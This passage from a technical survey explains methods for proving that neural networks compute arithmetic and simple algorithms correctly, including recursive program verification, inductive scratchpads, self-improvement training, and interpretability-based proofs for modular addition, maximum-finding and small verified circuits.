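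V must contain every case that can occur. Cai and colleagues worked out the cases for addition by hand, and suggest that it may be possible to automate this step. If they had overlooked a case, the model could make an undetected error there. The published set of 20,181 problems covers only additions in which both operands have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. This includes 109 + 101 but not 96 + 125 or 096 + 125. The researchers say that both restrictions can be removed, and that allowing leading zeros would make the set only slightly larger.

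The cases are easier or harder to find depending on what the network observes. In the original design for bubble sort, the network observed the numbers themselves, which made V unnecessarily large. Cai and colleagues instead had conventional code compare the two numbers and pass the result to the network. A single list of ten numbers then covered every case. They also replaced an earlier version of quicksort that generalised just as well as the final one, because it was so complex that the cases were hard to determine.

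Finally, the proof assumes that the network always gives the same output for the same sequence of inputs. Because computers round their calculations, different processors or software versions may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. These differences could change the network's output if the probability of ending a call were very close to 0.5, or if two subprograms had almost equal scores. A tester could measure the smallest gap of either kind on the verification set to find how much variation the guarantee can tolerate.

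Even with all these assumptions, the proof covers only one set of weights. A guarantee for other training runs would require a theorem about the learning method.

### Why the argument does not carry over to transformers

A transformer could write out the same steps in a scratchpad, but it computes each new token from all the text before it. Longer sums produce longer texts, so the number of possible inputs to a single step has no limit. Even if a transformer handles every pair of adjacent columns correctly in four-digit sums, it may treat the same pair differently in a 400-digit sum, where the positions and surrounding text have changed. An extra zero in front of each number made one of Shintani's small models fail.

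Ordinary attention also gives every earlier token some weight. Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 higher than each of the others. Attention exponentiates the scores, so the token gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + N − 1) among N tokens, which is 89% for 20 tokens but only 13% for 1,000. A network that relies on this token in short sums may therefore give it too little weight in long ones.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed this problem from an attention-based network by making each attention head select a single item and restricting the network's internal values to a finite set of states. They trained it on the correct state changes of algorithms for graphs, which are sets of connected points. The training graphs had at most 16 points, but the model got perfect scores on graphs of up to 1,600, and the finite states make it possible to prove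 that it is correct on graphs of any size. However, the network only selects which numbers, such as distances, to add, and a separate built-in module does the arithmetic.

Researchers have also given transformers something like a call stack. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a transformer can start a call by writing special tokens. Each call has its own text and returns only its result to the caller. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer that carries out procedure calls and tail recursion by rewriting its text. Such designs can keep irrelevant earlier steps out of a call, but a finite check would also require a fixed limit on the length of each call's text. In the general construction in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, that text can grow with the problem. For addition, one could instead restrict the scratchpad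 so that each step depends only on the previous one.

### Retraining and weaker supervision

A network that learns a new task may lose its guarantee for an old one. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, point out that further training changes the controller's weights, which means repeating the verification for every earlier task. In their experiments, even when the controller was kept fixed, a recursive system's accuracy on old programs fell from 100% to 12.9% or less after it learned new ones. Reed and de Freitas had earlier added a program for finding the largest number in a list without any loss on old tasks, but they tested only one new task.

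Xiao and colleagues proposed a controller that executes only four general templates, such as "repeat until a condition holds". It receives a signal indicating whether the condition holds, and the subprograms to call are stored separately. One can therefore verify the controller once, freeze it, and then check only the small networks that detect conditions for each new task. Xiao and colleagues proved that verified parts combine into programs that work on inputs of any size. For bubble sort, they estimated that this design reduces the number of test inputs from 2,078 to 123.

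The most extensive follow-up is *Differentiable Exact Learning* by Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026). They credit Cai and colleagues with proofs for all inputs, but argue that traces that mark every call and return reveal too much of the program's structure. Their controllers learn only from what an expert program reads, writes and does with its single pointer. The expert's internal states are hidden, so the controllers must learn their own way to remember information such as a carry.

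After training on 250 traces of decimal sums with at most three digits, the best controllers passed all tests up to the limit of 5,000 digits. Adding two numbers, each made of 5,000 nines, took more than 50 million correct actions in a row. Controllers trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits reached the test limit of 1,000 digits.

Papazov and colleagues do not treat these results as proof. They constructed a controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. They also proved that no algorithm can take any two controllers of this kind and compute a test length that would settle whether they always agree. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. The finite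 check for recursive addition still works because each call to ADD has a fixed number of steps and starts from zeros, a structure that other controllers may not have.

Because there were no resets between calls, Papazov and colleagues needed another way to get a finite number of cases. One of their methods groups similar hidden states of the trained network and treats each group as a single state, which produces a small table of rules. Proofs by induction show that these tables correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and a program checked the finite list of transitions.

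These proofs are about the extracted tables. They extend to the trained networks only if the hidden states match the table on every input, however long. Papazov and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. The proof by Cai and colleagues does not need it, because the resets limit each call to a sequence that the researchers could test on the trained network itself.

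## A scratchpad in which each step depends only on the last

A transformer that writes out its steps has no equivalent of the resets that let Cai and colleagues verify their recursive program. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues imitated a reset with an "inductive scratchpad", which hides every earlier step except the last one. Small models that used it added numbers up to about six times as long as those in training, but nobody has proved that the step they learned is correct.

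### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues began with puzzles that transformers can hardly learn at all without written steps. One example is

a>x; n>y; q>a; t>n; y>t; x>q; a?t

Each ">" is an arrow from one letter to another, and the task is to decide whether a path leads from a to t. The arrows here form two rings, a→x→q→a and n→y→t→n, so the answer is no. In other examples, the six arrows form a single ring with a and t on opposite sides, so the answer is yes. Counting letters doesn't help, because every letter has one arrow in and one arrow out in both cases. Looking at any two arrows doesn't help either, because every pair is equally likely under both answers. Three arrows can settle the question because they may form a ring.

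The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, make it possible to guess the answer noticeably better than chance. "Noticeably" means that the information these tokens and counts give about the answer shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. For the ring puzzle, the globality degree is at least half the number of letters.

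Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. They proved the "only if" part for a variant in which the arrows form either one long ring or three short ones, under technical assumptions about the network and its training. In the proof, the network starts with random position vectors and therefore has no bias toward any order of the arrows. Reordering the arrows produces many other tasks whose answers are almost unrelated to the correct ones, and the training signal that would single out the right task is exponentially small.

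In the experiments, a model with 10 million parameters had not learned the 14-letter puzzle after 100,000 training steps. It started to learn it within 30,000 steps when the training data also contained smaller rings. The barrier therefore depends on the mix of training examples as well as on the question.

Ordinary addition is not hard in this sense. The two digits in a column narrow the answer digit to two possibilities, so very few tokens are enough to beat chance. The parity of a string of bits (1 if the number of 1s is odd, 0 if it is even) isn't hard either, because the count of 1s determines it. The inductive scratchpad matters for these two tasks because it may help with longer inputs, which is a separate problem from the barrier.

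### Why ordinary written steps may not be enough

Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to what they call an "agnostic" scratchpad, where the model can write any notes and is trained only on its final answer. Useful notes could divide the ring puzzle into easy steps, but the model has to discover them. Training can favour one note over another only if it leads to better answers, and at the start no note does so measurably.

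The barrier disappears when the training data contains the right steps. For example, to find the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits, the scratchpad can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit. A small transformer learned this task easily. For the ring puzzle, the scratchpad contains the path along the arrows from a, written a>x>q>a, followed by 0 for "not connected".

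Even when each step depends only on the last, a model can learn a procedure that works only for the number of steps it saw in training. In one experiment, every puzzle had 24 letters, so the inputs were equally long, but the path took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model soon solved the 6-step puzzles perfectly but failed on the 12-step ones. It could solve those with an inductive scratchpad. The test was harsh on the ordinary scratchpad because all the training paths had the same length, and a mixture of lengths might have discouraged the model from relying on the step count.

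### Hiding the earlier steps

The inductive scratchpad adds two special tokens. A start marker separates the question from the working, and a state marker separates each state from the next. A state is whatever the model has to remember between steps. In the ring puzzle, it is just the current letter. If Q is the question and s[i] is the i-th state, then

s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i]),

where g is the step that the network learns. The state also determines when to stop.

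The simplest way to enforce this rule is to delete old states. For example, to write state 7, the model receives only the question, the start marker, state 6 and a state marker. During training, Abbe and colleagues get the same effect in one pass by including two copies of every state except the last. The model learns to write the first copy and reads the second when it writes the next state. An attention mask, which blocks attention between selected tokens, lets each second copy and the state after it attend only to each other and the question. Training ignores the model's predictions on the second copies so that each state counts once.

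The second copy keeps the model from indirectly using states before the last one. The model reads state 5 when it writes state 6, so its internal values for state 6 contain information about state 5. If it used the same values to write state 7, it could still draw on state 5 and, through it, on everything earlier. The second copy makes the model recompute the values for state 6 without that information.

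The position numbers also reset at every step. If the question and the start marker take up positions 0 to t − 1, the state that the model reads always starts at position t, and the new state follows directly. The model therefore writes the 50th state in the same range of positions as the second, and a longer calculation needs no new position vectors for the scratchpad.

### An addition in each format

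Abbe and colleagues designed two formats for addition. In the first, random blanks separate the digits of the question. The sum 94 + 31 may appear as `94__+3__1=`, followed by a `$` sign and some random filler, here `$xgwg6`. After the start marker, the states are:

```
[01]4[08]1c0r5$xgwg      4 + 1 = 5, carry 0
[00]9[05]3c1r25$xgw      9 + 3 + 0 = 12, write 2, carry 1
[-1]_[03]_c0r125$xg      no digits left, write the carry
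```

The numbers in square brackets are pointers that give the positions of the two digits in the question, counted from 0. The carry comes after c, and the answer so far comes after r and ends at the `$` sign. Each step adds a digit on the left and drops a character on the right, so this text never grows. To take a step, the model has to find the next digit of each operand in the question, read both digits, and add them to the previous carry.

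The second format shifts the operands so that the model never has to search. Random letters fill each operand up to a fixed width. For 46 + 98, the states are:

```
fs$46+ih$98=$kckn|0      carry 0
6fs$4+8ih$9=4$kck|1      6 + 8 = 14, write 4, carry 1
46fs$+98ih$=44$kc|1      4 + 9 + 1 = 14, write 4, carry 1
144$kc                   write the last carry
```

At each step, the last character of each operand moves to the front, so the next digits to add are always in the same two places, the right-hand ends of the operands. This format has no start marker. The question is part of the first state, and the model stops using it once it has written the next state, as with any other state.

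### Results for addition and parity

Abbe and colleagues trained models with about 10 million parameters ten times for each format, with different random seeds.

| Task and format | Longest in training | Longest handled, depending on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with random blanks | 10 digits | 18 to 20 digits |
| Addition with shifted operands | 4 digits | 26 to 30 digits |
| Parity with random blanks | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |

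The models may have made errors at these lengths. When Abbe and colleagues compared methods for parity, they counted a length as learned if accuracy was above 80% in the median run. The formats have a fixed width, 30 digits per operand for addition and 60 bits for parity. Because of the random blanks and filler, even short training examples place digits throughout that width.

Abbe and colleagues compare the inductive scratchpad directly with an ordinary one only on the ring puzzle. For arithmetic, they cite results from other groups. The closest comparison is with Shen and colleagues, whose scratchpad resembles the shift format but leaves earlier steps visible. It reached 12 or 13 digits after training on 10. The inductive scratchpad did better, but the models, training data and input formats also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding earlier steps. For parity,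 the advantage is small, since another group had already gone from 30 bits to 50 using an ordinary scratchpad with labels that matched each written step to its input bit.

### How close this comes to a proof by induction

The inductive scratchpad has the same structure as an inductive proof. The base case is that the model writes the correct first state for every question. The induction step is that it writes the correct next state from every correct state it can reach, and stops at the right time. If both are true, the model answers every sum that fits the format correctly, because each state depends only on the question and the state before it. This argument doesn't work for an ordinary scratchpad, where all the earlier steps stay visible.

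Abbe and colleagues trained the model to learn the step from examples and tested it on a sample of sums, but they did not prove either part. A finite check would have to run the trained model on every possible pair of a question and a state. With random blanks and a width of 30, there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of operands before counting the ways to place the blanks, so a complete check is infeasible.

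The main obstacle in this format is that the model can still attend to the question. The correct sum digit depends only on two digits and a carry, but the model can attend to all 61 positions that hold the operands and the plus sign, so verification requires showing that an irrelevant digit never changes the output. Blocking access to the question does not solve the problem, because the states in the shift format contain both operands in full. The step still has about 10⁶⁰ possible inputs, although the correct rule only adds two digits and moves the others along.

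If ordinary code moved the pointers and looked up the digits, the network would receive only two symbols, each a digit or a blank, and a carry of 0 or 1, so the check would cover 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. But this is close to the machine that Reed and de Freitas built, and it leaves the network little to learn beyond a table. Wei's cellular automaton for multiplication also keeps the number of cases small, by giving each cell information only from its neighbours. For a transformer that receives the whole state as input, the remaining option is to prove from its weights that the irrelevant tokens can't affect the result.

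### How errors accumulate

The errors of a learned step compound over a long calculation, as errors on close carries do in a long sum. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and later steps never repair the damage, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

which is roughly n × e while that product is small.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
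|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To get 99% of 1,000-step calculations right, a model can afford only about one error in 100,000 steps.

Some errors cancel out. If a running parity flips by mistake twice, it is correct again. If each of n steps independently flips the parity by mistake with probability e, and no other errors occur, the final parity is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2. For e = 1% and 100 steps, this is 43%, although the chance of at least one error is 63%. When a model adds numbers, however, a wrong digit stays in the answer.

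The formula treats errors as random, but a network that always picks its most probable token gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Its error rate is therefore the share of the states it meets that it handles wrongly, which can be exactly zero. The controllers of Papazov and colleagues took more than 50 million correct actions in a row. If each action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, the probability of such a run would be about 2 × 10⁻²². The run is good evidence that the controller makes no errors on the states it met, but it doesn't show how the controller handles states that this sum never produced.

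### Repeating a step inside the network

A model can also repeat a step without writing anything down. The model of Altabaa and colleagues does this for calculations modulo 23 by applying the same layers repeatedly. Each pass should calculate the values whose inputs became available in the previous pass, and deeper problems take more passes.

A problem counted as solved only if every value was right. The best transformer that wrote out its steps could solve problems with about 40 values, compared with 32 in training. The repeated layers did better, but their accuracy declined slowly as problems grew, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to small numerical deviations that built up from pass to pass.

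They reduced this drift by rounding the internal state after every pass. For each token, the model picks the most probable variable name, operation, value and role in the formula, and starts the next pass from these choices alone. This removes any deviation too small to change a choice. To deal with wrong choices, they corrupted some values during training so that the model learned to correct them on the next pass. With both measures, the model solved nearly all problems of up to 128 values, the largest tested. Later steps can now repair earlier ones, which breaks an assumption behind the error formula.

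Rounding makes it possible to check part of the computation exhaustively. A value that combines three earlier ones has 23³ = 12,167 possible inputs for each choice of operations, and a computer could test them all. But the attention layers first have to fetch the right three values from anywhere in the problem. Altabaa and colleagues found that these layers copy the variables' names and then locate where each one received its value. Their experiments explain why the method works on larger problems, but do not prove that it always fetches the correct values.

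### Training on the model's own answers

Another approach extends the training data one digit at a time. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) started with 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits of the operands and answers reversed. Their model had 14 million parameters and no positional encoding. In each round, it answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer than before, then trained on its uncorrected answers and all the earlier data. The final model was almost perfect on sums of up to 100 digits.

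This resembles an induction on length, with the correct sums as the base case and each round as a step from n digits to n + 1. But a round works only if the model already gets most of the slightly longer sums right, and nothing guarantees that. The weights also change in every round, so even a proof about one round's model would not apply to the next. Within each round, the model had to generalise by only one digit, and because it eventually trained on very long sums, its final score shows length generalisation only relative to the correct sums it received at the start.

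Errors here accumulate through the training data, because wrong answers at one length make the model worse at the next, where it produces more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call the resulting collapse an "error avalanche". With numbers in ordinary order, and starting from sums of up to 10 digits, the collapse happened within a few rounds. Many wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, accuracy was above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

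Multiplication needed stronger filtering, even with written intermediate steps. The model was first trained on correct products of numbers with up to five digits. After seven rounds without a filter, it solved only 13.7% of products of two six-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues then trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting and the length filter together produced nearly perfect results for nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than checking the product, because models with similar training can make the same mistake.

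A few wrong answers do not always cause a collapse. Lee and colleagues inserted artificial errors after 5 and after 20 rounds, and the model tolerated more of them after 20. Realistic errors, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more damage than random numbers. The model also memorised its mistakes. Its accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly fell further in later rounds, even as it learned to add longer numbers.

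Lee and colleagues also built a test for long chains of carries, with at least 500 sums for each chain length. They gave it to models that had started with 10-digit sums and gone through ten rounds. The model that used reversed numbers was almost perfect on every chain length, while the model that used ordinary order solved only 80% of the sums in which a carry passed through 20 columns.

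## Proofs of accuracy drawn from a network's weights

Proving from a transformer's weights that it handles its input correctly requires knowing what the weights do. Researchers understand this best for very small networks that add modulo a prime number p. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 is 2. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a circle in which 0 follows p − 1, which the Peano axioms forbid. Each number, including the answer, is a single token, so the network has no digits to carry and only has to learn a table of p² answers.

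### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They found that it turns each number into waves. Take a whole number k between 1 and p − 1, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and represents b in the same way. Products of these values give the point for a + b:

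cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The network then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only when p divides a + b − c, so only the correct answer scores 1.

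For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The two product formulas give (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point at 144°, where the number 2 is. The scores for k = 1, k = 2 and both together are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
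| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough in exact arithmetic, but the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one shrinks as the modulus p grows. Modulo 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, a lead of only 0.0015. Adding several frequencies increases the lead because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that adds modulo 59 with the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four had equal weight, the correct answer would score 4 and the best wrong answer 1.9. With a single frequency, the lead would be 0.006.

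That network uses a variant of the method that Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the "pizza" algorithm, to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Its attention always gives both numbers the same weight, so it starts from the midpoint between their two points instead of multiplying coordinates. In the example, the midpoint of 216° and 288° is at 252°. The MLP layer doubles this angle to 504°, which is the same as 144°. This method works less well when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle. All the scores shrink by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which makes the correct answer harder to tell from the others.

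### Why prove what a computer can enumerate

A computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. If every answer is right, the run proves that the network adds correctly modulo 113 on that computer. Yip and colleagues trained their networks until they solved all 3,481 pairs modulo 59, so no shorter argument could prove a higher accuracy.

A shorter proof is still useful because the computation needed to test every possible input grows exponentially with the length of the input. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for the ten-digit adders on AdderBoard. Researchers can develop a method that needs less computation on a small network, where they can compare its result with the true accuracy.

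The second reason is that a short proof tests an explanation of the network. Trying every pair doesn't require knowing how the network adds. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the weights, and if the network doesn't have that regularity, the proof will guarantee little. The interventions that Quirke and colleagues used on their addition circuits don't rule out rare errors from the parts of the network outside the mapped circuits, whereas a proof has to allow for the most harm those parts could do.

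### Bounds for a network that finds the maximum

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a simpler task than addition, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each proof has two parts. The first is a verifier program that takes the network's weights and returns a number b. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights in a network of this design, b is never higher than the true accuracy. People have to write the argument only once, and can then apply it to a trained network by running the verifier on its weights. The length of the proof is the number of operations in that run.

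A verifier that always returns 0 is valid and very short, but useless. One that runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs returns the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. The interesting verifiers are between these extremes.

The researchers trained 151 networks from different random seeds. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. When a number increases by 1, its attention score rises by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. So 40 gets about 12 times as much weight as 38. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

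The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that keep its maximum and last number and contain at most one other value, taken from the original. The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different values, which means about 64³ combinations of values instead of 64⁴ inputs. They called this the cubic proof.

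Shorter proofs must check even fewer combinations, so they treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst for each. For example, the last number also affects the scores directly, without passing through attention. The verifier can find the most harmful value of this effect once and use it for every combination, instead of computing the effect each time. The following figures are averages over the 151 networks.

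| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how much knowing which quantities matter can tighten a bound. Suppose that a score is f + g, where f = 10y and g = −10y + z, y is 0 or 1, and z is −1 or 1. The lowest possible score is −1. A verifier that minimises f and g separately gets 0 − 11 = −11, because it uses y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g. Since g depends mostly on y, the verifier can first move the average of g over z, which is −10y, into f. The first part then becomes 0 and the second becomes z, so their separate minimums add up to −1, the true minimum.

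Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies: the complete run, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of one type, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. For instance, one approximation assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. It gave tighter bounds when the part of the attention weights that tracks size was larger relative to the rest.

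A bound of 95.31% means that the verifier could not rule out failure on the remaining inputs, but the complete run shows that the network answers nearly all of them correctly. Any bound below 100% is still not enough for someone who wants a guarantee about every input. Because the verifier treats groups of inputs separately, one can at least find out which groups the guarantee covers.

The savings become much larger with more inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, checking every possible input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is impossible. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in less than two minutes, which is the best evidence that the method can do what enumeration cannot.

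### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, which are tables of weights. In the trained networks, the product is very close to the simple pattern in which attention depends only on size. But calculating the whole product takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried to approximate each matrix separately and bound the remainder. Each remainder was small, but when they assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

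Random errors mostly cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this. If 64 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 8, but a proof without information about the signs must allow for the worst case, which is 64. After a second step that combines 64 such sums, the typical error is about 64 and the worst case is 4,096. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors in a particular network cancel, in which case understanding the network better would not shorten the proof. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

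### The middle layer as an integral

Networks can find a maximum without an MLP layer, but the modular-addition networks need one. An MLP layer is hard to summarise because it is not linear. Each neuron in these networks applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs but not how it computes one from the other, and Zhong and colleagues established its effect by trying every input.

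Yip and colleagues found a short description of what the layer does in the pizza networks. The layer has 512 neurons, and almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. A neuron also has a phase φ, which is the angle by which its wave is shifted. The weights that lead from the neuron to the answers follow a second wave, with a phase that is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from a constant and the pizza factor, the neuron therefore adds

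ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum would be the integral of this expression over φ from −π to π. Let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU removes everything except the values of θ between −π/2 and π/2, and the second factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). The integral is then

cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos(θ)·cos(2θ) = (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − c)),

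because the remaining sine terms cancel by symmetry. This is the score that the network needs.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. The usual way to approximate the area under a curve is to add up the areas of thin rectangles. Here each neuron corresponds to one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines where to measure the height, and its weights determine the width.

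The curve's slope limits the error of such an approximation. In the part of the curve that matters here, the slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron measures the height, the rectangle's height is off by at most 2d. Adding up these errors requires only the phases and widths, not a, b or c, so a single calculation covers all inputs. Yip and colleagues add a term for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. Their calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights, about 131,000 in the MLP layer, while running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 456 million multiplications.

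These are the errors as a percentage of the average size of the wave:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are more than ten times the measured errors, but they are still informative, because assuming that the layer does nothing would give an error of 100%. Much of the looseness comes from unevenly spaced phases. Some of the errors cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, but Yip and colleagues did not find a low-compute way to prove how much.

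They bounded the output of one layer, not the accuracy of the network, and the bounds are too weak to prove that the network adds correctly. If we again give the four frequencies equal weight and ignore the pizza factor, the correct answer leads by 2.1. Relative to the height of a wave, the four proved error bounds add up to about 1.4, so the correct answer could lose 1.4 while a wrong answer gains 1.4, which would reverse their order. With the measured errors, the gap could shrink by only about 0.2.

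Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron fitted the pattern of one frequency per neuron. Across these 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the pairs of network and frequency. For those pairs, the median proved error was about half the error obtained by assuming that the layer does nothing.

Even in such a small network, the explanation needed a correction. The whole network's scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This second response helps the correct answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

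### Solvers and circuits in larger models

Gross and colleagues studied networks without an MLP layer, and Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention. Language models have many MLP and attention layers, and nobody has explained an entire language model. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, therefore tried to verify circuits, which are small parts of a transformer that can perform one task by themselves.

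He used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can be satisfied. The constraints encode the circuit and the condition that its answer differs from the specification on some allowed input. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuit is correct on every allowed input. Otherwise, it returns an input on which the circuit fails.

Somani directly verified two circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. One chose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the other chose between two types of closing bracket. Each task had only 128 inputs. Somani verified that the circuits always agreed with a short reference program and gave the same answer when irrelevant text changed. He also verified that every connection mattered for at least one input and that small changes to the final internal values never altered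 the choice.

The same approach was intractable for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention multiplies values from one token by values from another, and each token in this model has 768 values. When the solver treats the input as unknown, both factors are unknown, and constraints with products of unknowns are much harder to solve than linear ones.

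Somani also failed to find small circuits that were exactly right. One bracket circuit was perfect on the 512 prompts used to select it but got one of 256 new prompts wrong. A later version answered all 512 new prompts correctly, but only because it kept all 144 attention heads. The best quotation-mark circuit had 17 connections and made one mistake in 512 prompts.

Somani then changed the model so that he could verify it. He removed the normalisation steps, which rescale the internal values using division and square roots. He replaced the selected attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by fixed rules, and retrained only the weights that carry information into and out of these programs. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three connections. He verified all four properties for it on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

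Somani acknowledges that one could check a list of prompts by running the circuit and comparing the answers. The proof adds most for the last property, which concerns small changes to the internal values, because there are infinitely many such changes and they cannot all be tested. If the chosen answer leads another by a margin m, and every final value may change by up to ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' output weights. If m is larger than this product, the other answer cannot overtake the chosen one. All 1,280 prompts passed this test for ε = 0.01.

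This guarantee applies only to the modified circuit and those prompts. The solver found an input outside that set on which the circuit fails. Without the selected heads, the rest of the model still closed quotation marks correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to do the task. Proving the circuit correct therefore does not prove the model's answers correct. Both tasks consist of copying the type of an earlier symbol, so the results do not cover sums.

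### Networks defined inside Lean

A proof about a network can also fail because it describes a slightly different network from the one people run. Developers typically train a model in one program and convert it to another format for verification, and the conversion can change what an operation means. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean. It uses the same definition to run the network, train it and state theorems about it.

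The proofs mostly rely on ranges. If the inputs lie within certain limits, one can calculate limits for every later value, including the scores. Simple ranges lose information about how values are related. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, subtracting its range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. More refined methods track these relations by bounding each value with linear functions of the inputs. On 30 problems about recognising handwritten digits, simple ranges proved none of the required properties, and the best linear method inside Lean proved six.

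Programs outside Lean can search for better bounds, and one found bounds sufficient for 13 of the 30 problems. George and colleagues accept a result only after Lean has checked the bounds against its own definition of the network. In another example, a classifier correctly recognised 349 of 360 images of digits. Lean's checker certified for 318 images that changes of up to 0.02 in the inputs could not alter the answer.

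The other case studies concern a controller that must keep a system stable and a network that approximates the solution of a physical equation. The digit classifiers recognise numerals but do not calculate with them, so none of these results concerns arithmetic. However, TorchLean provides a language in which one could state that a particular network adds correctly and have a machine check the proof.

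### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

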